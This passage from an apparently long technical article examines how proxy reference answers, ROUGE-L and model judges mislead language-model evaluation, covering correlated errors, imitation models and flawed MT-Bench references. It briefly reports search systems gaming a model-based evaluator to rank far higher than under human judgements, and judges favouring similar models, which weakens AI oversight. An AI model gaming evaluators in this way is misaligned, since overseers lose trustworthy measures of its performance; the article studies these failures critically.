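The researchers then replaced the system's retrieved passages with random paragraphs from Wikipedia. If the answers depended on the passages, this should have made them much worse, but average ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. Human raters preferred the answers written with the retrieved passages in 40% of comparisons and those written with random passages in 33%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the system was set to vary its wording more, raters slightly preferred the answers written with random passages.

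In this second experiment, ROUGE-L correctly gave almost the same score to two sets of answers that people also found about equally good. But the leaderboard score does not show that the system was using what it had looked up. The system could often rely on what it had learned in training, partly explaining its score, because at least 81% of the validation questions also appeared in the training data in paraphrased form. It failed by the definition of task understanding used here, because its answers did not depend on the input as they should.

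### Stock phrasing

Chatbots tend to add standard phrases to their answers, and these count towards overlap as much as the content does. Suppose the reference answer to a question about a clinic's Saturday hours is "Sure! Here are the Saturday hours. The clinic is open from 10 to 1. Let me know if you need anything else!" Only "10" and "1" give the hours. An answer that changes them to "9" and "5" but copies everything else matches 20 of the 22 words and scores 0.91. The correct answer "The clinic is open from 10 to 1" scores 0.53.

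With proxy references, candidates trained on the reference model's answers are the most likely to share its habits, and so to score higher on every prompt. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examined the effects of such training. A GPT-2 model and two LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, were trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers then compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which were which.

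The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, general problem solving and programming, the imitation models did no better than they had before training, and sometimes did worse. Adding more conversations didn't help. The models had learned to write confident, well-organised answers. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explain the difference between two machine-learning algorithms with an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing paragraph that begins with "Overall". ChatGPT's explanation is mostly right, but everything in the imitation model's list is wrong.

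Gudibande and colleagues show that a model can acquire a stronger model's style without acquiring its knowledge, and an overlap metric gives credit for style. They did not compute overlap with ChatGPT's answers, so the study doesn't show how much imitation affected ROUGE-L scores. The crowdworkers' ratings also show that confident but false answers can win votes, so validating a metric against votes alone is less convincing.

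The paper's title overstates its results, because imitation worked well when the training data covered the skill that the test measured. LLaMA models trained on 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers became much more accurate on such questions and came close to ChatGPT. Starting from a larger model helped more than training on more conversations.

Later work is also more favourable. The students in *MiniLLM* learned from the teacher's probabilities for each word, which were unavailable to the models that imitated ChatGPT. In 2025, Chang and colleagues trained a stronger base model on good references and found gains on general benchmarks and in a separate check of facts. So a high overlap score from a distilled model sometimes reflects real improvement. But the score needs support from a test that style can't influence, because the GPT-2 student that beat its teacher on ROUGE-L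 trailed far behind it in GPT-4's grades.

### Length, and errors that favour one method

The effect of length is easiest to see in research on hallucination detectors, which guess which of a model's answers are false. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers really are false, and many have used the 0.3 threshold on ROUGE-L to decide. A detector can then score well by predicting which answers ROUGE-L will mislabel.

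*The Illusion of Progress* first checks these labels against human ones. Three people graded each of 200 answers that a Mistral model gave to real search queries. The researchers chose the answers to include many on which ROUGE-L disagreed with a judge model (GPT-4o-mini, given the reference answer).

| Labels from | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
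| Judge model | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

Precision is the share of answers labelled false that people also found false, and recall is the share of all false answers that were labelled false. (In the paper's discussion, ROUGE has high precision and low recall, but in its table and abstract, ROUGE has low precision and high recall.) The last column matches Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

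The figures fit a single set of counts, in which people found 70 of the 200 answers false. The judge labelled 91 false and was right about 67 of them, while ROUGE-L labelled 167 false and was also right about 67. ROUGE-L rejected 100 of the 130 correct answers. This rate is higher than it would be in a random sample because disputed cases were chosen. The direction of the errors is still informative, and the most common error was rejecting correct answers that were longer than the reference.

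The standard measure of a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector gives each answer a suspicion score. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for the Mistral model on the full set of search queries.

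| Detector | What it measures | AUROC, ROUGE-L labels | AUROC, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens in the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Eigenscore | Differences inside the model across repeated answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How unlikely the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | Differences in meaning across repeated answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |

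With ROUGE-L labels, counting tokens is the best of these methods. Semantic entropy is the worst, although it is the best with judge labels. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but that figure divides the difference by the lower value, 0.584. Measured from the higher value, 0.852, the drop is 31%. It may be more helpful to say that perplexity's margin over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084.

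Ordinary noise in the labels could not produce this result. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the answers labelled correct are really false, and a share $\beta$ of those labelled false are really correct. If these errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, a detector with a true AUROC of $A$ will have a measured AUROC of

$$A' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

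The factor $1 - \alpha - \beta$ is never greater than 1, so labelling errors that are unrelated to a detector's scores can only pull the result towards 0.5, which makes good detectors look worse. Labelling errors could lift a detector from about 0.58 to 0.85 only if they were related to its scores.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) proves a general version of this point and shows how it relates to answer length. One common detector multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers nearly always look more doubtful. ROUGE-L's F1 also gives longer answers lower scores when the reference is short. The detector and the labels then agree about long answers, whether or not those answers are false.

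One study tested eight detectors on four datasets and four models, changing only the rule that labelled answers as correct. The ranking of the detectors changed with the rule. Simple counts of tokens or characters were competitive when the labels came from ROUGE or from metrics that compare vectors, but ranked last when judge models supplied the labels. Length did somewhat better in *The Illusion of Progress*, where it still beat perplexity under the judge's labels. False answers in that paper tended to be longer, so length does help identify them, though much less than the ROUGE-L results suggest.

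Santilli and colleagues had four people grade each of 450 answers. The graders agreed with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 to 0.86. ROUGE-L's agreement with them was about 0.46 at a threshold of 0.1, about 0.2 at 0.3, and zero at 0.5. Recall alone reached 0.71 to 0.75 when an answer had to contain every word of the reference in order. Extra words don't lower recall, so it has no bias against long answers. But this also lets a model get perfect recall by listing several answers, one of which is correct, such as "yes or no" when the reference is "yes".

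The problem is smaller when answers are already about as long as the references. *The Illusion of Progress* gave a Llama model five sample questions with very short answers, and perplexity then had an average AUROC of 0.783 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.784 with judge labels. However, a change in length alone can change the AUROC. When the paper repeated the content of Mistral's answers four times, an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE-L labels rose to 0.964, although the repetition did not affect whether the answers were true.

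An error that depends on length likewise favours whichever candidate model writes answers closer in length to the references. That is the terse candidate when the references are one word long, and the wordy one when they are long, as in ELI5 or a set of chatty answers from a strong model.

### When the wording of the instruction changes

A model that grasps a task should give the same answer when someone rewords the instruction without changing its meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, tests this with ROUGE-L on 11 datasets held out from training. Each dataset has 5 to 15 human-written instruction templates. The four base models are from the Llama and Qwen families and have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

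The gap between the best and the worst template was between 34% and 57% of a model's average score. A model with an average score of 50 and a gap of 34% would score 17 points higher with its best template than with its worst. Differences between systems in the distillation papers are often below one point, so a result from a single template could easily depend on which one the researchers chose.

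Even this gap understates how much the answers change. The thesis compares it with the changes on individual items:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between the best and worst template, after averaging over items}}{\text{gap between the best and worst template on each item, then averaged}}$$

Suppose a model gets item 1 right only with template A and item 2 right only with template B. Both templates average 50%, so the first gap is zero, but each item changes from right to wrong, so the second gap is 1. $\rho$ is therefore 100%, meaning that none of the instability shows in the averages. Across the thesis's datasets and models, $\rho$ averaged 54%, and for Qwen3-8B it was 41%. It was only about 15% on one dataset, where a few templates were bad for nearly every item. In general, though, much of the instability would remain after removing the bad templates.

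Part of the gap between templates could come from ROUGE-L, since a new wording may change the form of a correct answer. The thesis also uses a method that avoids free text. It computes the probability the model assigns to each allowed answer and picks the most likely one. With this method, the gap shrinks for all four models. This could mean that part of the ROUGE-L gap comes from the form of the answers, or that choosing from a list is easier than writing an answer.

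Individual outputs suggest that form is only part of the explanation. The thesis examines six especially unstable items from COPA, a test in which the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects. The Llama model with 1 billion parameters always wrote one of the two options, so the format was right, but its choice changed with the template's wording. A high score on those items under one template would have been luck.

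Stable answers don't prove understanding either. A version of the same model trained to give steadier answers gave the same answer under every template on four of the six items, but one of those four answers was wrong. A model that always picks the first option would also be stable under rewording, but it would fail if someone swapped the options.

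## What errors in the reference answers do to the score

When a model writes the references, some will be wrong, and even a perfect scoring rule can't correct for that. To isolate the effect of these errors, suppose the rule always detects whether two answers agree, and each prompt has one right answer, however a candidate words it.

### Agreement with an imperfect key

A candidate can agree with the reference because both are right or because both make the same mistake. The candidate's score is therefore

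$$A = P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{both wrong in the same way})$$

where each $P$ is a share of the prompts. The table applies the formula to three candidates, using references that are right on 80% of prompts.

| Candidate | True accuracy | Both right | Same wrong answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Errors independent of the reference model's | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
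| Repeats all the reference model's errors | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The perfect candidate loses a point wherever the reference is wrong. The 90% candidate and the reference are both wrong on 2% of prompts (0.1 × 0.2). If these are yes-or-no questions, the two wrong answers must match, so the score is 0.74. If they are open questions with many possible wrong answers, the two will seldom match, and the score stays close to 0.72. The 70% candidate makes every mistake the reference model makes and errs on another 10% of prompts. Only those extra mistakes lower its score, so it gets 0.90, the highest of the three, despite being the least accurate. The reference model itself, scored against its own answers, would get 1.00.

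Subtracting the candidate's true accuracy $c$ from its score gives the size of the error:

$$A - c = P(\text{same wrong answer}) - P(\text{candidate right, reference wrong})$$

Wrong references affect the score only on the prompts where they occur. A candidate's score is too high if it repeats the wrong answer on those prompts more often than it gives the right one, and too low if it does the opposite. The score can't be off by more than the share of wrong references, so they can reverse the order of two candidates only if their true accuracies differ by less than twice that share. If 98% of the references are right, the wrong ones can't reverse a true lead of more than four percentage points. That is reassuring when comparing very different models, but the distillation papers often report leads of less than one point.

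Wrong references reverse a ranking on average only if candidates share the reference model's errors. If the candidates' errors are independent of the reference model's, each extra point of true accuracy in the example adds between 0.6 and 0.8 points to the score, so a better candidate still ranks higher, but by a smaller margin. The scores don't show what share of the references is wrong. Someone has to check the references by hand, which is how errors in MT-Bench's GPT-4 answers were found.

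The same arithmetic applies to ROUGE-L, but the differences are smaller. Suppose that every reference and answer is a ten-word sentence like "The clinic is open from 10 to 1 on Saturdays", and that answers that disagree differ in both times. Agreement then scores 1 and disagreement scores 0.8, so a candidate's average is $0.8 + 0.2A$. The perfect candidate gets 0.96, the 90% candidate about 0.95 and the 70% candidate 0.98. The ranking is as wrong as before, but the scores are now so close that ordinary differences in wording could easily hide the effect or produce a similar one.

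### The ceiling on measured performance

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have argued about this problem at length. They test a search system with a fixed set of documents, a set of search requests, and *relevance judgements*, an answer key that records which documents the system ought to find for each request. At TREC, a yearly competition run by the US standards institute NIST, trained assessors have traditionally made these judgements. They can't read every document, so they read the ones that the competing systems ranked highest, and the scoring treats the rest as irrelevant.

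Language models can now make such judgements cheaply, but Soboroff (2024) argues against using them in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. He starts from the claim that searching and judging are the same problem, since both require predicting which documents are relevant. An evaluation treats one set of predictions as the truth and scores the other against it. One could equally score the assessor against the search system.

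The rest of the argument follows almost by definition. A ranking gets the highest possible score if it puts every document marked relevant in the key ahead of every other document. If a system improves on the key by finding a relevant document that the judge overlooked, the scoring counts that document as a mistake and the system gets less than full marks. Whoever writes the key therefore sets the limit on measurable performance. Soboroff accepts that this is also true when people write the key, since a second human assessor, scored as a search system, would fall short of a perfect score simply by disagreeing with the first. But he thinks human performance is a sensible ideal for a search system, whereas the performance of last year's model is not.

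His claim that searching and judging are the same problem has some experimental support. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tested re-rankers, which are models that improve the order of search results, as judges of relevance. They did better than UMBRELA, a leading tool for judging relevance with a model, in around 40% to 50% of cases.

Soboroff goes further and predicts that a new, better model will score lower than the old one that wrote the key. The prediction is right, because the old model's answers match the key everywhere. But his conclusion that such a key can measure only systems worse than the state of the art when the key was made seems too strong. In the table above, the perfect candidate and the 90% candidate are both better than the reference model, and the perfect candidate scores higher than the 90% candidate. The key therefore ranks these two correctly, although it can't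 show that either is better than the reference model. It can't rank them correctly against candidates that share the reference model's errors. Errors in the key certainly put a ceiling on the score, but how much they distort a ranking depends on how the candidates' errors are related to the reference model's.

Soboroff himself gives an exception to the argument. A model can write a useful key if it has information that the systems under test lack. He cites a 2007 experiment in which Stefan Büttcher and colleagues trained a classifier on some of the human judgements and used it to fill in missing ones. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) also fits this exception. In it, small classifiers trained on human judgements for a topic completed the remaining judgements better than prompted language models did.

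The exception also applies to proxy references. If a question comes from a passage, researchers can show the passage to the reference model and withhold it from the candidates, or they can give the reference model a worked solution. Its answers may then be much better than anything it could write unaided, which raises the ceiling. In most of the studies described so far, though, the reference model was given only the same prompt as the candidates. Its only advantage was being stronger, so it has no advantage over a stronger candidate.

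### Popularity and performance

Soboroff had encountered a version of this problem in 2001, when he and two colleagues tried to rank search systems without human judgements. They pooled each system's top-ranked documents and treated a random selection of them as relevant. The resulting ranking was surprisingly similar to the official one, but it placed the best systems among the worst.

In 2003, Aslam and Savell, in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems*, offered an explanation. They measured how similar two systems are by dividing the number of documents that both returned by the number that at least one of them returned:

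$$\text{similarity}(1, 2) = \frac{|D_1 \cap D_2|}{|D_1 \cup D_2|}$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the sets of documents that the two systems returned. They then averaged each system's similarity to all the others and ranked the systems by this average. The calculation uses no information about relevance, real or invented.

Aslam and Savell tried the similarity ranking on the systems from five years of TREC. Its Kendall's τ with the official ranking was between 0.40 and 0.58, similar to the 0.39 to 0.52 for the ranking based on random judgements. The two unofficial rankings agreed far more closely with each other (0.75 to 0.86) than either did with the official one. Aslam and Savell concluded that the random judgements had measured "popularity" instead of performance.

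Popularity works as well as it does because systems are usually more right than wrong. Soboroff reports that in one year's data, an average of 11 systems had found each relevant document, compared with 3 for each irrelevant one. A system that returns what the others return will therefore mostly return relevant documents. Popularity fails for the best systems because they find relevant documents that the others miss, and a measure of similarity can't distinguish unusually good systems from unusually bad ones.

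A proxy reference from a single strong model is better than an answer drawn at random from a crowd, and scoring against it is unlikely to put excellent candidates at the bottom. But it has a milder form of the same weakness, because a candidate can differ from the reference by being better as well as by being worse. Louis and Nenkova's comparison with pooled summaries also assumes that most systems select sensible content. Aslam and Savell call this a justifiable "good faith" assumption. It holds for average systems but fails for the best ones, which are usually the ones researchers care about.

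### The case for model-made judgements

One defence of model-made judgements is that the human key isn't perfect either. *UMBRELA* (2024), which introduced the tool of that name, argues that a model may do better than an assessor who knows little about the subject and misunderstands what the searcher wants. If so, a model-made key could reach higher accuracy than a human one.

The main evidence on this side comes from TREC itself. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024), which Soboroff co-authored, compared UMBRELA's judgements, made by GPT-4o, with those of NIST's assessors. It used 77 sets of search results from 19 teams and 27 search requests that the assessors had judged without help from a model. Both the assessors and the model graded passages from 0 to 3. The researchers then used each set of grades to score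 every set of results by nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages come first.

Over the first 20 results, τ between the two system rankings was 0.89, so only about 5% or 6% of system pairs changed places. On single requests, the average τ was 0.55. Agreement is usually weaker for grading single answers than for ranking systems, and Upadhyay and colleagues claim only that the model's judgements can replace human ones for ranking systems. They also tried letting assessors correct the model's grades, or removing passages the model had graded irrelevant before the assessors saw them. Neither of these more expensive procedures produced rankings that agreed noticeably better with the fully human ones.

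The model was more lenient than the assessors, but it wasn't always wrong when they disagreed. For the question "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", an assessor gave full marks to a document about people of Ashkenazi Jewish, or Eastern European, heritage. The model graded it as irrelevant, and Upadhyay and colleagues think the model's grade was right. They had no second group of assessors, so it is hard to know how much more the model disagreed with the assessors than another person would have.

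*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) replied within weeks. Some of the systems were so poor that any method could have identified them. Without the bottom 15, τ falls to 0.84, with about 8% of pairs in the opposite order. This modest change broadly confirms the original result. However, one outlier, which used a model-based evaluator to choose its results, scored 0.81 under the model's judgements and 0.63 under the human ones. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* recounts that the critics also described a purpose-built entry that came 5th under the automatic judgements and 28th under the human ones.

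In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) then tested what would happen if every team did this, by reordering the results of each of the best 60 systems according to UMBRELA's grades. The systems improved according to human assessors, so UMBRELA's grades are informative. But when the same grades were also used to score the systems, τ between the model-based and human rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and the two rankings ordered 18% of system pairs differently. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human grades.

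I take these results to be compatible with the 0.89.

Few entries in the original competition contained a model-based evaluator, so most systems' errors had little to do with UMBRELA's. Unrelated errors shrink the differences between systems without changing their ranking. Re-sorting the results by UMBRELA's grades gave every system UMBRELA's errors as well as its correct judgments. A validation study covers only the kind of system that took part in it, and Dietz and colleagues expect more systems to adopt model-based evaluators because they help.

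*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* has the closest real counterpart to the perfect candidate in the worked example. The researchers used the human judgements to put 100 search results per request into the best possible order, then compared this ideal ranking with rankings by actual systems. The table gives some of the nDCG scores for the first ten results on requests from TREC 2019.

| Ranking | Human judgements | Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements |
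|---|---|---|
| Ideal order according to the human judgements | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Same, with the top and bottom results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Ranked by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Ranked by RankT5, a model from another family | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |

Both model-based rankings score below the ideal ranking and its swapped version on the human judgements, but above both on Gemini's. The advantage isn't limited to Gemini's own family, since RankT5 gains nearly as much. However, the ideal ranking comes from the human judgements, so it is guaranteed first place in the human column, just as the reference model is guaranteed full marks on its own answers. The table proves that the two sets of judgements differ on what good results look like. Concluding that Gemini is wrong requires trusting the human assessors more, and a defender of model-made judgements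 might not.

The effect of these errors also depends on the kind of score. *NormasTCU* (2026), on searches of Brazilian legal documents, found that a model marked too many documents as relevant. Its judgements were good enough to compare systems on measures that depend on the order of the results, such as nDCG, but not on measures that count how many of the first ten results are relevant. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* also found that models were lenient, but to much the same degree with every system, which left the ranking intact. The systems in the table above, however, did not all benefit equally.

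### How often models make the same mistake

The argument so far depends on how often a candidate and a reference model err together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

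| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

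Kim and colleagues then took the most accurate model from each company or model family, treated its answers as the key, and compared every other model's score with its true accuracy. This amounts to a test of proxy references with a perfect scoring rule. Models weaker than the model that supplied the key scored too high, especially those from the same company, and stronger models scored too low. The result applies to proxy references more directly than most research on judges does because no model graded anything, although Kim and colleagues describe this as a study of judge models.

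Their figure of 60% is high enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose again that the references are 80% right, and that a candidate with a true accuracy of 70% is also wrong on three quarters of the prompts the reference model gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 15% of prompts and, at the 60% rate, give the same wrong answer on 9%. The candidate is right and the reference wrong on another 5%, so the candidate's score is 0.70 + 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.74. A candidate that is 75% right but whose errors are independent of the reference model's scores only 0.63. The three quarters is an assumption, but a plausible one, since weaker models will often fail on questions that a strong model gets wrong.

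Models can share wrong answers for reasons other than shared training. Multiple-choice questions often include a tempting wrong option, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike. Some of the "errors" on which the best models agree may be correct answers to questions whose answer key is wrong. Models also probably give the same wrong answer less often in free text than when choosing among four options, because free text allows many more wrong answers. The 60% figure is therefore better as evidence that errors are related than as an estimate of how often a candidate will repeat a mistake in a proxy reference.

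Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. For models with accuracies $c$ and $r$ and independent errors, on questions with $k$ options, the expected agreement is

$$A_{\text{chance}} = c\,r + \frac{(1-c)(1-r)}{k-1}$$

With four options, this puts the 90% candidate at 0.727, within the range given earlier. Their measure is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

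$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

(The full version uses the probabilities that a model gives to all the options, not only its chosen answer.) In the worked example, the perfect candidate has a κ of 0 with the reference model, and the candidate that repeats all the reference model's errors has a κ of 0.76. Their raw scores of 0.80 and 0.90 are much closer together. But calculating κ requires the true accuracies, so it doesn't help when a test has no human-checked answers.

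Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models, comparing each one with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. If the trend has continued, a 2026 reference model shares more of its errors with its strongest competitors than the models in the study did. It also makes fewer errors on any given set of prompts, which lowers the maximum error in a score. Which effect is larger depends on the prompts, and people who build new tests tend to choose prompts that are hard for current models.

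In a separate experiment, nine judge models marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without seeing reference answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, and the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). A Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The correlations can't prove that similarity caused the higher marks. They also concern judges that rely on their own knowledge, which an overlap metric doesn't have, so the reference model's errors can affect an overlap score only through the references it wrote.

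Shared errors also limit what researchers gain from using several reference models. Suppose the reference is the majority answer of three models, each 80% right on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, it is right 80% of the time, no better than one model alone. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that real models fall between these two cases.

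### Candidates related to the reference model

A candidate that was trained on the reference model's outputs, or that comes from the same family, may share its mistakes as well as its phrasing. Shared phrasing raises the candidate's score on every prompt, and shared mistakes add to that only where the reference is wrong.

Matching the references' phrasing probably raises ROUGE-L much more than matching their errors does. In the ten-word clinic sentences, a candidate that repeated every error in the references would score 1.00, only 0.04 more than the perfect candidate. In the last section's example, where the reference had a chatty opening and closing, a correct plain answer scored 0.53, and the same content in the reference's style would have scored 1.00. That example is extreme, but even a tenth of the difference would outweigh the gain from repeating the errors. A multiple-choice study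 like that of Kim and colleagues can't measure the effect of phrasing, because the answers it compares are option letters.

Earlier research on automatic metrics found a related bias. Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, studied three metrics, BARTScore, T5Score and GPTScore, which use a language model to score a summary. The score is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to the summary's words:

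$$\text{score}(h) = \sum_{t} \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, S)$$

Here $h_t$ is word $t$ of the summary, $h_{<t}$ is the words before it, and $S$ is either the original article or a human-written reference summary. A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so I would expect it to assign high probability to its own summaries too.

Liu and colleagues had versions of BART, T5, GPT-2 and GPT-3 summarise 500 articles from each of two news collections, then scored the summaries with 18 versions of the metrics. The metrics tended to give higher scores to summaries from the model they were built on, especially when the size and fine-tuning also matched. This bias was weaker when the metric used a human reference than when it used only the article. On two other sets of summaries, which had human ratings, none of the metrics agreed strongly with those ratings, so the higher scores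 don't seem to have reflected better summaries. The models are now very old and the sets with human ratings were small, but the explanation doesn't depend on either.

ROUGE and BLEU contain no language model, so this bias can't arise when people write the references. Proxy references bring it back, because candidates then have to match words that the reference model finds likely. Liu and colleagues found that a reference weakens the bias, but this gives no reassurance about proxy references because their references were written by humans and had no connection with the models under test.

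A judge can prefer a related model's choices without preferring its style. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the documents in 4,000 request-document pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged both versions. The rewritten documents got no higher grades than the originals. Yet the same judge strongly favoured rankings made by models, so it agreed with them about which documents were relevant. This is weak evidence about overlap metrics, because a judge of relevance can ignore phrasing, while ROUGE-L compares only the wording.

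To tell how much a related candidate gains from shared errors and how much from shared wording, researchers could ask people to mark which references in a sample are right. The candidate can't gain from a shared error when the reference is right, so if it outscores an equally accurate unrelated candidate on those questions, the likely reason is wording. For the wrong references, someone can read the candidates' answers and count how many repeat the mistake. The same sample would supply the figures for a statistical correction of the score.

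An easier precaution is to choose a reference model from a different family than any of the candidates. Dietz and colleagues recommend something similar for judge models, which is to reserve one family for evaluation, or to let several models vote and leave out any that share a lineage with the system under test. For overlap scores, this should remove much of the advantage in phrasing but would do less about shared errors. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong, and coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. On HuggingFace the corresponding figure was about 40%, with roughly seven points more for a shared company and eight for a shared architecture. Most of the agreement on wrong answers occurred without any family connection, so it would remain if the reference model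 came from a different company.

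## Giving the reference to a judge model instead

The calculations in the last section assumed a scoring rule that always detects whether two answers agree. ROUGE-L is far from that. A judge model with the reference in its prompt comes much closer. For each prompt, a program fills a template with the question $q_i$, the reference $a_i$ and the candidate's answer $R_i$, and the judge $J$ returns a verdict:

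$$v_i = J(q_i, a_i, R_i)$$

where $v_i$ is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". The candidate's score is the average verdict. This is *single grading*. In *pairwise grading*, the prompt contains two candidates' answers and the judge picks the better one. Judges sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, so researchers often run each pair in both orders and count a tie if the verdicts differ.

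A typical template states that the reference is always correct and instructs the judge to compare the candidate's answer with it, list any mistakes, and give a verdict in a fixed form that a program can read.

### What the judge repairs

ROUGE-L compared two answers with the reference "The drug is safe for pregnant women". It gave 0.93 to the same sentence with "not" added and 0 to "Expectant mothers can take it without risk". A competent judge model should mark the first wrong and the second right. It should also accept "1813" inside a sentence about Jane Austen, because the extra words don't change the answer.

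The benefit is easiest to measure for errors in the form of an answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 36 open-weight models to 15 sets of questions. They prompted the models to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. A program searched for that phrase and compared what followed with the reference, using exact match for multiple choice, ROUGE-L for questions about a passage and a symbolic checker for mathematics. A large judge model, given the reference in its prompt, also labelled every answer. Eleven people made 3,212 judgements on a random sample and agreed with the judge's labels 97.5% of the time.

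The program's errors were large and uneven. It underestimated Llama-3 70B's mathematics accuracy by 30.4 points, 29.0 of them from answers it could not find in the text. On questions about a passage, Gemma-3 27B nearly always used the right form but still lost 28.7 points, often because its answers were wordier than the references. In multiple choice, Qwen-3 32B fell almost 18 places in the ranking of 36 models.

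Neither a judge model nor ROUGE-L is meant to correct a wrong reference, but the scoring error can be larger with a judge. In the ten-word clinic sentences, an answer that disagreed with the reference about the opening hours still scored 0.8 on ROUGE-L. A wrong reference therefore lowered a correct answer's score by only 0.2 on that prompt, whereas a judge that follows the reference would give the answer zero.

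### MT-Bench and the area of a triangle

Reference-guided grading of chatbots goes back to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Lianmin Zheng and colleagues published in 2023 with GPT-4 as the judge. They noticed that GPT-4 sometimes approved wrong answers to simple mathematics problems that it could solve when asked directly. They therefore had the judge solve each problem first, in a separate query, then put its solution into the grading prompt as the reference. In a small test on mathematics questions, this cut the judge's failures from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

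The references GPT-4 wrote became part of the benchmark. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) manually checked the 40 references for mathematics and reasoning and found that 15 (37.5%) were wrong or inconsistent. An inconsistent reference had the right final answer but incorrect reasoning.

One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 chose a suitable formula:

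$$\text{area} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|x_1(y_2 - y_3) + x_2(y_3 - y_1) + x_3(y_1 - y_2)\big|$$

With these corners, the three terms are 0, −3 and −3, which add up to −6, so the area is 3. GPT-4 wrote the second term as +3, got a sum of 0, and concluded that the points lie on one line and form no triangle. A judge that relies on this reference fails every candidate that answers 3 and passes any that makes the same sign error.

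Sun and colleagues' raters had given GPT-4's reference answers very high marks, but their tasks were easier to check and mostly easier to answer than the MT-Bench questions, where 15 of 40 references were bad. The MT-Bench figure comes from a small set of questions in areas where GPT-4 was weak at the time, so it doesn't estimate how often a 2026 model errs. It does show that a widely used answer key can contain many errors without its users noticing.

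### Judges compared with financial analysts

To find out how much the reference matters, Krumdick and colleagues needed questions with trustworthy answers. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote and checked 160 business and finance questions with full worked answers, which took about an hour per question. The researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions, with corrected references, for a total of 200. Six models, ranging from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered every question, producing 1,200 answers.

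Three annotators marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not sure, and one wrong step made the whole answer incorrect. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict and kept 1,036 for single grading. Five of the six models then served as judges, each voting five times on every answer.

The measure of agreement is again Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. If the judge and the annotators each approve half the answers, a κ of 0.68 means they agree on 84% of them. The table gives GPT-4o's κ in single grading, from the paper's April 2026 revision.

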